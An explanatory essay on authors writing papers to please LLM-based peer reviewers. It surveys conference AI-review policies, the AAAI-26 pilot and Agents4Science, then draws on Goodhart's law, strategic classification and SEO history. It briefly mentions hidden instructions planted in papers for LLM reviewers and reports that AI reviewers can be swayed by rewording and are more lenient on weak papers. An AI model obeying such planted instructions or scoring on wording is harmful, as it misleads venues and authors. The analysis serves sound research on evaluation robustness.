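# How authors optimizing for machine reviewers could reshape the scientific literature

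## Where have machine reviewers entered peer review?

Peer review is the practice by which researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. For most of its history, only people read the submissions. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, can now also read a paper and write about it. Some reviewers paste the papers they receive into a chatbot, and a few journals and conferences run their own machine reviewers, which are LLM-based systems that review a paper, score it, or both. Authors who expect a machine to judge their work have a reason to write for it, much as website owners learned to write for search engines. The strength of that incentive depends on where machines already read submissions and how much their assessments count.

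### How people decide on a paper

Much of the leading work in computer science appears at conferences, which review papers on a fixed schedule. The 2026 guidelines of CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, describe a typical sequence. Authors submitted in mid-November 2025, and each paper went to an area chair, a senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Area chairs suggested reviewers, and a matching algorithm made the assignments within limits on workload and conflicts of interest. Each paper had at least three reviewers, who did not know who the authors were and filed written assessments in January. The authors then had a week to write a rebuttal, after which the reviewers and the area chair discussed the paper and the reviewers updated their ratings. The area chair drafted a recommendation and checked it with two other area chairs. The six program chairs,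 who ran the whole process, made the final decision in February.

Reviewers therefore advise rather than decide, but part of their advice is numerical. In its reviewer handbook, NeurIPS (2026), another of the largest AI conferences, asks reviewers to rate a paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. It also tells area chairs to pay more attention to the comments than to the scores, while noting that chairs only rarely overrule unanimous reviewers. Organizers can also desk-reject a paper, which means rejecting it without a full review or regardless of one. Several conferences now use desk rejection as a punishment, so reviewers who break the rules may have their own submissions rejected.

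Journals review papers continuously. An editor picks a few referees, reads their reports, and rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for changes, sometimes over several rounds. The reports are usually prose. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared the journal *Nature Communications* with the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR reviewers fill in a structured form with scores, while the journal's referees write a free-form report with no numerical score.

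Both systems run on volunteers, and the AI conferences no longer have enough experienced ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. To handle them, AAAI recruited over 28,000 reviewers and chairs, nearly three times the size of the previous committee. NeurIPS 2025 had 21,575 valid submissions, accepted 5,290, and needed 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs. Growth on this scale means more papers per person, less time for each, and more reviewers with little experience. Under those conditions, an LLM that produces a plausible review in minutes appeals to organizers as well as tired reviewers.

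Machine involvement in peer review ranges from reviewers who consult a chatbot without disclosing it to one experimental conference where machine scores determined which papers a human expert would read. In between, some venues permit machine help, and some commission machine reviews themselves.

### Use that nobody announced

A survey of roughly 1,600 academics in 111 countries found that more than half had used AI while reviewing, according to Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*, a digest of a *Nature* news story. Nearly a quarter said they had increased their use over the past year. Fichtl and colleagues give the share as 53% and credit the survey to Frontiers, a publisher that offers its reviewers its own AI platform. "Used AI" covers everything from fixing a sentence to generating the whole report, so the figure is a poor guide to how often AI, rather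 than the reviewer, judged the paper.

ICLR publishes its reviews, and Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran an AI-text detector on those for the 2026 conference. The detector sorts text into five levels, from fully human-written through light, medium and heavy AI editing to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

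Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector, and the article ends by urging conferences to adopt detection. The result still deserves some weight, because Emi also ran the tool on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT. It labelled none of them as fully AI-generated and wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited. So it seems unlikely that many of the 15,899 reviews were written by people with a stiff style.

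The 2022 reviews contain no AI-edited text, so the control cannot measure how well the tool distinguishes reviews that a person thought out and an LLM rewrote from reviews that an LLM wrote from scratch. That distinction is needed to know who judged the paper. The control also cannot measure how much AI text the detector misses, because it includes only human text. Emi found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. Scores would probably be similar if reviewers had used LLMs only to polish their own opinions, so this is indirect evidence that some did more than that. But the difference could also arise if lenient or hurried reviewers are more likely to use LLMs.

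ICLR was similarly cautious about detectors. After the figures came out, its program chairs said they would use detection tools only to pick out papers and reviews for a closer look. Because the tools can mistakenly flag human writing, the program chairs would act only where an area chair or senior area chair found concrete problems, such as invented references or false claims.

### What the rules let reviewers do

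The large AI conferences have chosen quite different rules. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* recounts that the organizers of the International Conference on Machine Learning heard from senior researchers who thought a total ban on LLMs unrealistic, and from others who stressed the damage done when reviewers hand over their judgement. The organizers settled on two policies. The conservative Policy A forbids LLMs at every stage. Policy B lets reviewers give the paper to an LLM that does not train on it and ask questions about it, but not ask for an assessment. Authors state whether they require A or allow B, and a reviewer who requires A for their own paper must be willing to review under A.

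For 2026, ICLR relied mainly on disclosure and on holding reviewers responsible for what they post. Its later, stricter *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use an LLM on any part of the text to also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchange with the LLM. Authors never see this record, but senior chairs can compare it with the final review. ICLR adds that reviewers might consider skipping the LLM and submitting the original.

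NeurIPS combined a general ban with an experiment that enrolled consenting reviewers and papers whose authors had consented. It randomly assigned each review to one of three conditions: no LLM, an LLM with minimal guidance, or an LLM with structured guidance. Area chairs then assessed the reviews without knowing the condition. CVPR stayed closest to a plain ban, arguing that a review must express the reviewer's own opinion and that online chatbots may keep what people type into them. Its training page for reviewers limits grammar checks to phrases of under about 50 words.

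| Conference | Reviewers may | Reviewers may not | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026, Policy A | Use search engines and spelling or grammar checkers that happen to contain an LLM | Use LLMs in any other way | Possible desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers |
| ICML 2026, Policy B | Give the paper to a privacy-compliant LLM, ask it clarifying questions, find related work, polish a finished review | Ask for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, an outline, questions for the authors or a full review | Same as Policy A |
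| ICLR 2026 | Use an LLM to improve grammar and clarity | Breach confidentiality, or post false or invented content | Mandatory disclosure; possible desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers |
| ICLR 2027 | Use AI tools in a limited way to assist their own writing | Use AI for the initial assessment, or let the final review depart substantially from it | Disclosure, original assessment and LLM exchange on file; possible desk rejection or limits on future submissions |
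| NeurIPS 2026 | Use the conference's own LLM, on designated papers only | Use any other LLM, or any LLM on the remaining papers | The conference logs all exchanges with its LLM |
| CVPR 2026 | Research background that does not involve the submission, check the grammar of short phrases | Share the paper's content with an LLM; draft, paraphrase or translate a review with one | Possible desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers and a two-year bar on submitting |

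Medical journals have stricter rules on AI use by reviewers than AI conferences do. In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the reviewer rules of 63 highly ranked conferences in AI and language processing and 48 medical journals, the eight with the highest impact in each of six clinical fields. Among the conferences, 32 allowed some AI use, 13 prohibited it, 17 had no policy, and one, AAAI, ran an AI review system itself. Among the journals, 28 prohibited reviewers from using AI at all, including *The Lancet* and *JAMA*. Another 18 allowed some use, but 15 of those forbade uploading the manuscript, which rules out having an ordinary chatbot read it. Only one journal had no policy. Fichtl and colleagues connect the difference to medicine's older system of publication ethics, in particular the shared recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which most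 medical journals follow. The sample covers only elite venues in two fields, and policies at smaller journals or in other fields, such as economics, could be quite different.

Policies on AI use don't show what reviewers actually do. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) concludes that current evidence documents the spread of these policies better than their effectiveness. It cites comparisons in which AI-assisted writing grew similarly at journals with and without a policy, though these can't show whether the policies had an effect without knowing when each journal adopted its rules. Some reviewers do break the rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, over reviewers' violations of its LLM rules.

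### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI supplied machine reviews itself. In autumn 2025, each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. They were non-decisional, meaning they could not by themselves decide whether a paper was accepted. Biswas and colleagues, who built and ran the system, describe the pilot as the first full-scale live study of AI reviews at a major conference.

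Simply asking an LLM for a review tends to produce a mediocre one, so the team built a chain of steps around GPT-5, the most capable OpenAI model available to them at the time. Software first converted each PDF into structured text, because the model misread equations and tables when given only the PDF. The model then made five passes over the paper, covering its story (the problem, the gap in earlier work and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations during the evaluation and correctness passes, and search the web for related published work during the significance pass. The system then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. A second, smaller model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive wording or clues to the authors' identity, and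 the team inspected every review it flagged. The reviews took less than a day to generate and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

The team also surveyed authors, reviewers and chairs, and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents marked their agreement on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria, with the largest gaps in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points respondents had not considered (0.61), and suggesting improvements to presentation (0.54) and research design (0.49). Human reviews did better on the other three, as respondents thought the AI reviews made too much of minor issues (a gap of 0.38), contained more technical errors of their own (0.22) and gave slightly more wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Overall, 53.9% judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2%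 did not. Authors viewed them more favorably than reviewers and chairs did.

The 320 usable written comments show the weaknesses more clearly. The most common complaint was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact, followed by nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings of the paper and a shallow grasp of particular fields. In a separate test, the team used an LLM to plant 783 errors of the five targeted kinds in published AAAI papers and counted how many each system caught. A single request to the model caught 43%, while the full system, using the same model, caught 64%. It caught about three quarters of the planted errors in evaluations and correctness, which can be checked inside the paper, but only 45% of those concerning significance.

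Of the reviewers and chairs who responded, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said that it had not. Taken at face value, an effect on roughly one respondent in seven is a fair amount for a review that had no vote. Few real venues have measured this influence, but the result is uncertain because people chose whether to respond and may not know what swayed them. The responses also include few of the people closest to the decision. Of the 1,434 responses about AI reviews from the reviewing side, 1,305 came from ordinary reviewers and only 12 from area chairs, who, along with senior committee members, could read the AI reviews when choosing which papers advanced to the second phase.

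AAAI kept the AI review for its 2027 conference. The review still includes no ratings or recommendations, and humans still make every decision. Assigned reviewers see it only after submitting their own reviews, which should keep it from influencing their first impression. Senior committee members also receive AI-written summaries of the reviewers' discussion. Among the 48 medical journals in the 2026 survey, Fichtl and colleagues found one with an official AI-assisted reviewing programme, *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*.

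### Machine scores as a gate

At Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, LLM scores determined which papers advanced. The organizers wanted to test how well LLMs write and review science, so they required AI systems to be the main authors, with humans as co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers desk-rejected 62 of the 315 submissions as incomplete. Three LLMs (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6, following the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines. The organizers had tuned the LLMs' instructions on past ICLR papers so that their scores would track human ones.

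The 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went on to a human expert, who did not see the LLM reviews. The organizers weighed the expert and LLM reviews and accepted 48. The 174 papers that averaged below 4.0, more than two thirds of those scored, were rejected on their LLM scores alone.

The three models agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs. GPT-5 gave a mean score of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23, and Gemini sometimes extravagantly praised papers that the human expert doubted. On the 79 papers that experts also scored, GPT-5 differed from the human score by an average of 0.91 points, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73. A panel without Gemini would almost certainly have passed fewer papers at the same threshold, so an author's chances depended partly on which companies' models were on the panel.

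They probably depended on the instructions as well. GPT-5 was the harshest judge here, but when Fichtl and colleagues had it review 50 ICLR 2026 submissions, it gave a mean score of 6.8, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. The papers and scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that authors and organizers can't count on a model being equally severe in every setting.

The Agents4Science results don't show how many good papers the filter rejected, which is the most important thing to know about a filter, because human experts scored only the papers that passed. Estimating that number would require experts to score a random sample of the low-scoring papers too.

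### What an author can tell in advance

Authors who submit to AAAI know that a machine will review their papers and that people with a say in the decision will see its reviews. For the 2026 round, AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* told authors that they could not run their papers through the system beforehand and did not need to format them specially for it. Biswas and colleagues withheld the exact prompts, partly to make it harder to tune papers to them. Authors could rebut the AI review as they would a human one.

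At ICML 2026, authors could partly decide whether LLMs were used in reviewing their papers. Requiring Policy A kept LLMs out, provided reviewers obeyed it. If an author allowed Policy B, a reviewer might understand the paper partly through an LLM's explanations, even if the verdict was the reviewer's own. Authors who consented to the NeurIPS experiment also knew that an LLM might help review their paper.

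Elsewhere, authors have to guess whether a machine will review their paper, and a venue's written rules are weak evidence. Papers in the ICLR 2026 sample that Fichtl and colleagues studied averaged just under four reviews. If Emi's 21% is right and those reviews were spread randomly across papers, a paper with four reviews had about a 61% chance of receiving at least one that was fully AI-generated. The true chance would be lower if the detector mistook heavy editing for full generation, and higher if it missed machine text. ICLR had mandatory disclosure and penalties, but an author there would still have been unwise to assume that only people would judge the paper.

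Conference organizers have begun to expect authors to write for machine reviewers. Some respondents to the AAAI survey worried that authors would optimize papers for AI preferences instead of scientific quality. NeurIPS prohibits hidden instructions to an LLM, but describes a "gray zone" in which authors adjust their visible text so that an LLM will review it favourably. It warned reviewers with access to its LLM to keep this in mind, partly so that authors who had written for people would not be disadvantaged.

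## Why would authors write for a machine reviewer?

A single acceptance at a leading AI conference can change a researcher's career, as Baumann, Pei and colleagues point out in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). Authors therefore already write with reviewers in mind. They polish the English, redraw the figures and answer likely objections in advance. Much of this makes papers better to read. But authors can tailor a paper only so far, because they don't know who the reviewers will be, can't ask them for a verdict before submitting, and wait about two months for one set of reviews at a conference like CVPR.

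Machine reviewers remove most of these limits. AAAI and Agents4Science both relied on commercial models that authors could use too. An author can't reproduce a venue's reviewer exactly without its prompts, but can cheaply get a review from the same model, revise the paper and repeat. *Review Arcade* (2026) argues that authors who suspect an LLM will review their paper have a reason to optimize for it, and simulates authors who revise repeatedly in response to LLM reviews. In a single round of revision, Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM a paper's source file and an AI review, asked for a rewrite, and found that scores from machine reviewers rose. They note that any author could do this without breaking a conference's current rules.

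Evidence from real venues that machine involvement changes an author's chances is indirect. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. Among similar papers, those with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher, and 4.9 points higher if they were borderline. The researchers inferred AI use from the text of the reviews, so some labels are probably wrong. The gap also reflects which reviewer a paper got, and doesn't show that an author can gain the same advantage through wording. It does suggest that a slightly more favorable review matters most near the acceptance threshold, where many authors expect their papers to fall.

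### One tactic, many papers

Tricks aimed at LLMs probably work on more reviewers than tricks aimed at people, since a phrase that impresses one human reviewer may irritate the next. When Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers assess 60 ICLR 2026 papers, the AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The models could be detecting real merits that people miss, but their reviews were also repetitive in ways that had little to do with the papers. The most common phrase in the GPT reviews ("if not, can you comment on") appeared for 13.3% of papers, and the most common one in the Claude reviews ("how does the method handle") for 21.7%, while no phrase in the human reviews reached 1%.

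An author who knows the stock questions can answer them in advance in every paper. Other authors can copy the tactic, and a software company could build it into a writing tool. No tactic would work every time, because a correlation of 0.49 still leaves plenty of disagreement and the three models at Agents4Science differed widely in severity. But a tactic that takes a few minutes is still worth using if it works often enough to justify that time.

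### Goodhart's law

Economists and anthropologists described the general problem long before LLMs. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about measures of Britain's money supply, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, by Hood and Piotrowska, traces how later writers broadened this claim. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on Keith Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper *'Improving ratings'* (1997) discusses the "audit explosion" in British universities, where outside bodies had begun to scrutinize teaching, research and administration.

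Gaming here means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Hood and Piotrowska illustrate it with a 1950s Soviet cartoon, possibly apocryphal, of a factory that met its annual target for nails, set in tons, by making one enormous nail. The nail was real and no rule forbade it. A presentation-only revision, which changes a paper's wording, framing or order but not its methods, data or results, can also be gaming, even though the results are genuine and the rules usually allow authors to rephrase them.

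*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal, each of which has a counterpart in peer review.

- *Regressional.* If a score equals quality plus random error, the papers with the highest scores will tend to have both high quality and lucky errors. Their true quality will on average fall short of their scores. This happens even if no author tries to influence anything, and no imperfect measure escapes it.
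- *Extremal.* A relationship that holds for ordinary cases may fail for extreme ones. The Agents4Science organizers tuned their reviewers on past ICLR papers, whose authors had mostly written for people. Scores that track quality in those papers may not do so once authors have revised a paper ten times against an LLM.
- *Causal.* Whoever uses the measure can break it by intervening. Suppose that careful authors tend to include a frank section on limitations. If a conference then requires one from everybody, the section stops distinguishing careful authors from careless ones.
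- *Adversarial.* Other people, with goals of their own, act on what they know about the measure. Authors want acceptance, the venue wants good papers, and authors can exploit any gap between the two.

Writing for a machine reviewer is mainly the adversarial kind, though authors may produce it through the other kinds, for instance by pushing their papers into an extreme style. The distinction affects which remedies work. A conference can reduce random error by averaging more reviews, but averaging doesn't remove a bonus for certain wording if every copy of the same model gives it.

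### Rules that authors can pay to satisfy

Computer scientists study this situation as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children with more books at home do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose students, but parents who learned of this could buy an attic full of unread books.

In their model, a Jury publishes a rule *f* that labels every possible input as accepted (+1) or rejected (−1). A Contestant with the original input *x* may change it to another input *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses *y* to maximize *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a Contestant whose original input would be rejected changes it if they can reach an accepted input at a cost below 2. The Jury wants its decision on the altered input to match the correct decision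 on the original one. Because it moves first, it can take the Contestant's response into account when choosing the rule.

In peer review, the venue is the Jury and the author is the Contestant. Suppose papers have a true quality between 0 and 10, the venue wants every paper of at least 7, and authors can add up to 1 point to their score by rewording and consider acceptance well worth the effort. If the venue announces a cutoff of 7, authors whose papers are between 6 and 7 will reword them and get in. If the venue anticipates this and announces a cutoff of 8, only papers with a true quality of at least 7 can reach it, so the venue accepts exactly the papers it wants.

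Authors whose papers fall between 7 and 8, however, now have to reword them to get the place they deserved anyway, and those who can't or won't will lose it. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Dragan and colleagues (2018) prove more generally that, in their model, whenever the institution does better by guarding against gaming, the burden on the people it judges increases. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) adds that some social groups may find it harder than others to change their inputs, so a rule that allows for an average amount of gaming can burden groups unequally.

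A venue could instead keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues don't consider this a robust defense, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from past decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy favors insiders who know how the system works. In peer review, these might be people who helped build a conference's reviewing system or have seen many of its reviews. Still, partial secrecy probably makes some tactics less effective. Most models in this field assume that people know the rule, but *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for people who don't fully understand the rule or the causes behind it. This is closer to the situation of an author who can pay to use the reviewing model but hasn't seen its prompt.

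### When real work pays better than gaming

An author who expects a strict machine reviewer might also rerun a weak experiment or correct a proof, which the venue would welcome. The model of Hardt and colleagues leaves this out because it treats every change as a distortion. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when a rule will lead people to improve and when it will lead them to game it.

They use the example of a student whose grade depends on a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 units to each mark, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, the student gains more by cheating. If both count equally, an hour of studying raises the average by 2 and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by only 1.5, so the student studies. Matching the gains from an hour of studying would take 40 minutes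 of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If cheating and copying each added 5 units an hour, it would take only 48 minutes, and no weighting of the two marks would lead the student to spend the whole time studying.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if people can replace the desired effort with less of some other effort and do at least as well on every feature the evaluator observes, they will never choose the desired effort. This holds for any rule under which doing better on the features never hurts. If no such replacement exists, a weighted sum of the features is enough to induce the desired effort.

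In peer review, authors are most likely to choose real work over gaming when real work improves several parts of an assessment at once and gaming improves them one at a time. LLM rewriting could weaken that advantage, because one rewrite can make a paper look sounder, clearer and more significant. Suppose an hour of new experiments raises a paper's soundness and significance scores by 2 points each, and an hour of rewording raises them by 3 points each. Forty minutes of rewording then raises both scores as much as an hour of experiments, so the venue can't fix the problem by changing the weights on its review form. It would have to assess something that rewording can't improve, such as whether the code reproduces the results.

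The model probably overstates the problem because it assumes that an hour of rewording is always worth the same amount of experimental work. In practice, the third rewrite surely adds less than the first, and an author who can gain no more from rewording still has a reason to improve the research. It is also often unclear whether a change only raises the score or also improves the paper, since a clearer explanation may do both.

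Even authors who improve their papers honestly may work mostly on what a machine checks well. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) draws on Holmström and Milgrom's economic theory, which predicts that people judged on only some of their tasks will shift effort to those tasks. AAAI's system, for instance, was much better at catching errors in evaluations and correctness than errors about significance. Such a reviewer gives authors more reason to check their calculations than to choose an important question.

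*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) models authors' choice between acceptance-oriented research, planned around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers, whether human or machine, either assess papers carefully or rely on signals of merit that are easy to check, which the model calls proxy assessment. The advantage of acceptance-oriented research is the value of the extra chance of acceptance plus the value of any resources it saves. This advantage changes linearly as proxy assessment becomes more common.

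In an example with invented numbers, an acceptance is worth 100 hours of an author's time. Careful reviewers accept 35% of exploratory papers and 25% of acceptance-oriented ones, while proxy reviewers accept 20% and 40%. If both kinds of paper take equally long to produce, authors gain more from acceptance-oriented work once proxy reviewers do more than a third of all reviewing. If AI tools cut 5 hours from the time needed to produce an acceptance-oriented paper, the threshold drops to a sixth, even though reviewers' standards haven't changed. Liu, Wang and colleagues present their model as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast of what any conference will do.

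### What happens when places are limited

In the example with a cutoff of 7, the venue could accept every paper that met its standard. But most selective venues accept a fairly stable share of submissions. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic ranking*, put this share at about 20% for major computer science conferences and argue that competition for fixed places changes the analysis. An author's score then matters only relative to other authors' scores.

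Suppose a venue accepts the top 30% of papers, and quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each paper's score equals its quality, plus 1 point if it is reworded. If nobody rewords, the cutoff is 7 and the average quality of accepted papers is 8.5.

If a random half of the authors reword their papers, more papers score above 7, so the venue has to raise its cutoff to 7.5 to keep accepting 30%. Reworded papers then need a true quality of at least 6.5, which 35% of them have, while the rest need at least 7.5, which 25% have. The average true quality of accepted papers is then 8.46.

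If all authors reword, every score and the cutoff rise by 1, so the venue accepts the same papers as before.

| Who rewords, and what they gain | Score cutoff | Acceptance rate with rewording | Acceptance rate without | Average quality accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | – | 30% | 8.50 |
| A random half; 1 point | 7.5 | 35% | 25% | 8.46 |
| Everybody; 1 point | 8 | 30% | – | 8.50 |
| Everybody; 2 points below quality 7, 1 point above | 8.5 | 30% | – | 8.42 |
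| Everybody; 4 points below quality 7, 1 point above | 9.5 | 30% | – | 7.75 |

Quality falls only slightly in the second row because only papers near the cutoff gain or lose places. Out of 1,000 submissions, about 25 papers with a quality between 7 and 7.5 lose their places to about 25 with a quality between 6.5 and 7. The other 275 accepted papers stay the same, so an editor who looked only at the quality of the published papers would hardly notice the change.

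The unfairness is much larger. Two groups of equally good authors have acceptance rates of 35% and 25% only because one group reworded. In the example chance decides who rewords, but in practice that would depend on money, access to tools, knowledge of the tactic and willingness to use it. Rewording can also correct an existing unfairness. If half the authors lose a point because they write in a second language, their acceptance rate starts at 25% and the others' at 35%. When they use an LLM to recover that point, both rates become 30% and average quality rises to 8.5. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) cites evidence that AI-assisted scientific writing grew by about 400% between 2021 and 2024 in non-English-speaking countries, compared with 183% in English-speaking ones, so some of the authors who reword are probably making up for a language disadvantage.

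When every author rewords, the waste is greatest and the unfairness disappears, because each has spent time or money for the same chance as before. Hakobyan, who models authors choosing how much to polish their papers, calls the result "pure rent dissipation", meaning people spend resources competing for a fixed prize without adding to it. Liu, Garg and Borgs prove a related result, that applicants who all face the same costs keep the same ranking after their efforts.

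Refusing to reword doesn't protect an author from the effects of others' rewording. In this example, rewording raises an author's chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points whatever the others do. The first author to reword goes from 30% to 40%, and the last goes from 20% to 30%. Rewording is therefore worthwhile for any author who values the effort it takes at less than a tenth of an acceptance. An author who knew exactly where the paper stood would reword only if it was within a point of the cutoff, but few authors know that, so most would reword in case it mattered. If an LLM does the job in minutes, the total waste is modest. The field also gets sooner to the point where everyone rewords and the original order returns, though readers then have a literature written for machines.

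With a fixed score threshold, like the one at Agents4Science, the venue in the example would keep its cutoff at 7 even if everybody reworded their papers. It would then accept 40% of papers, with an average quality of 8.

Rewording could also change the order of papers if it helps some more than others. Weak papers might gain more, for example because good authors already write well and have less to fix. A gradual difference need not change the order. If the gain shrinks steadily from 2 points for the worst paper to nothing for the best, better papers still score higher, but the scores are closer together, so random reviewing errors decide more cases. Scores may already be bunching in a similar way without rewording. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs in which LLM-associated reviews were more lenient toward weaker papers.

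Quality suffers more when weak papers overtake strong ones. In the last two rows of the table, papers below 7 gain more than the rest, and the loss persists even though everybody rewords. Average quality falls to 8.42 with an extra gain of 1 point and to 7.75 with an extra gain of 3 points, at which point half the accepted papers have a quality below the original cutoff. The loss grows with the square of the extra gain, because a larger gain both displaces more papers and replaces them with worse ones. A sharp jump at exactly 7 is artificial, but the pattern suggests that a venue should worry more about a large bonus available mainly to bad papers than about a small one available to every paper. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a related conclusion mathematically in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure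 further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

All of this assumes that machine reviewers respond to wording, and the two recent models of AI in peer review differ on that point. In Hakobyan's model, a reviewer who reads the paper reports its quality plus a bonus for polish, while a reviewer who submits an AI-generated report supplies pure noise, unrelated to the manuscript. As AI reviewing spreads, polish therefore helps a paper less and authors waste less effort on it, but editors also learn less about the papers. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, assessment that takes little effort can favor papers written to score well on it, so the incentive grows. The rewriting experiment by Baumann and colleagues is evidence against Hakobyan's assumption, since a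 machine reviewer that produced only noise would not have given higher scores to the rewritten papers.

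## What happened when web pages were written for search engines?

Web publishers have been writing for machines since the 1990s. Search engines score pages automatically, and a high position brings visitors and often money, so publishers change their pages to raise the score, a practice called search-engine optimization (SEO). Search companies approve of some tactics, such as using the words people search for, and forbid others, which they try to detect. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) calls the two kinds white hat and black hat, as the industry does. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) puts the value of the SEO industry at $80 billion and cites a study that classed 58% of more than 250,000 search results as certainly optimized.

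### Keywords and links

Early search engines ranked pages largely by how well their words matched the query. Publishers responded with keyword stuffing, repeating likely search terms far more often than a reader would want. They also abused the keywords meta tag, a line in a page's code, hidden from visitors, where the owner could list the page's topics. Google (2009) gave the example of a site owner who copies words from a competitor's tag into his own and adds the competitor's company name. By then Google ignored the tag in its web rankings because of past abuse. Honest sites lost little, since they could still describe themselves in their visible text.

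Links between sites seemed harder to fake. PageRank, Google's original ranking method, treated a link as a recommendation and gave more weight to links from pages that many other pages recommended. Publishers then built link farms, groups of sites that exist mainly to link to one another or to paying customers' sites. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* calls link spam probably the most common black-hat tactic.

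Google's best-known response was the Penguin update of April 2012, which lowered the rankings of sites that Google believed were breaking its guidelines. Google (2012) declined to reveal the signals it used. The trade publication Search Engine Land reported in *Google Launches "Penguin Update" Targeting Webspam In Search Results* that the change would affect about 3% of searches. Google had said the update targeted spam in general, but six months later Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012) reported that it seemed mainly to have hit sites with too many low-quality links pointing to them. Penguin was riskier for honest sites than dropping the keywords tag, because owners don't fully control who links to them, and a business could lose rankings over links that a hired consultant had bought years earlier.

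### Mass-produced pages

Other publishers exploited the text itself. Content farms published many cheap articles written to match popular searches, and scrapers copied text from other sites. In February 2011, Fortune's *Google cuts its content farm subsidy* reported an extraordinary amount of complaining about Google's failure to filter them out.

In February 2011, Google launched the Panda update, which lowered the rankings of sites that copied others or added little of value. According to *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), the change noticeably affected 11.8% of searches. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to all English-language users and began to bring back the judgement of human readers by using data, where it had high confidence, on which sites people had chosen to block.

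Panda made mistakes, though nobody has published a reliable count of them. *Google Panda*, an archived Wikipedia article, records that Google received many complaints on its forum that copied pages now outranked the originals, and that it asked the public for examples. Search Engine Land's *Lookback* adds that the update hit websites of all sizes, across industries, not only content farms. The complaints can't be used to estimate an error rate, because owners who lose traffic have a reason to call their sites honest. But Google's request for examples suggests it took the problem seriously.

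In August 2022 Google added a signal meant to favor pages that inform people over pages created mainly to rank well. Search Engine Land's *Google algorithm updates* reports that the overall effect was fairly small and fell mostly on a few categories, such as ringtones, coding and song lyrics. The signal applied to whole sites, so weak pages could lower the ranking of a useful page on the same site. *User First Intelligence* (2026) notes that Google was still issuing spam updates in August and September 2026.

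### The long-run result

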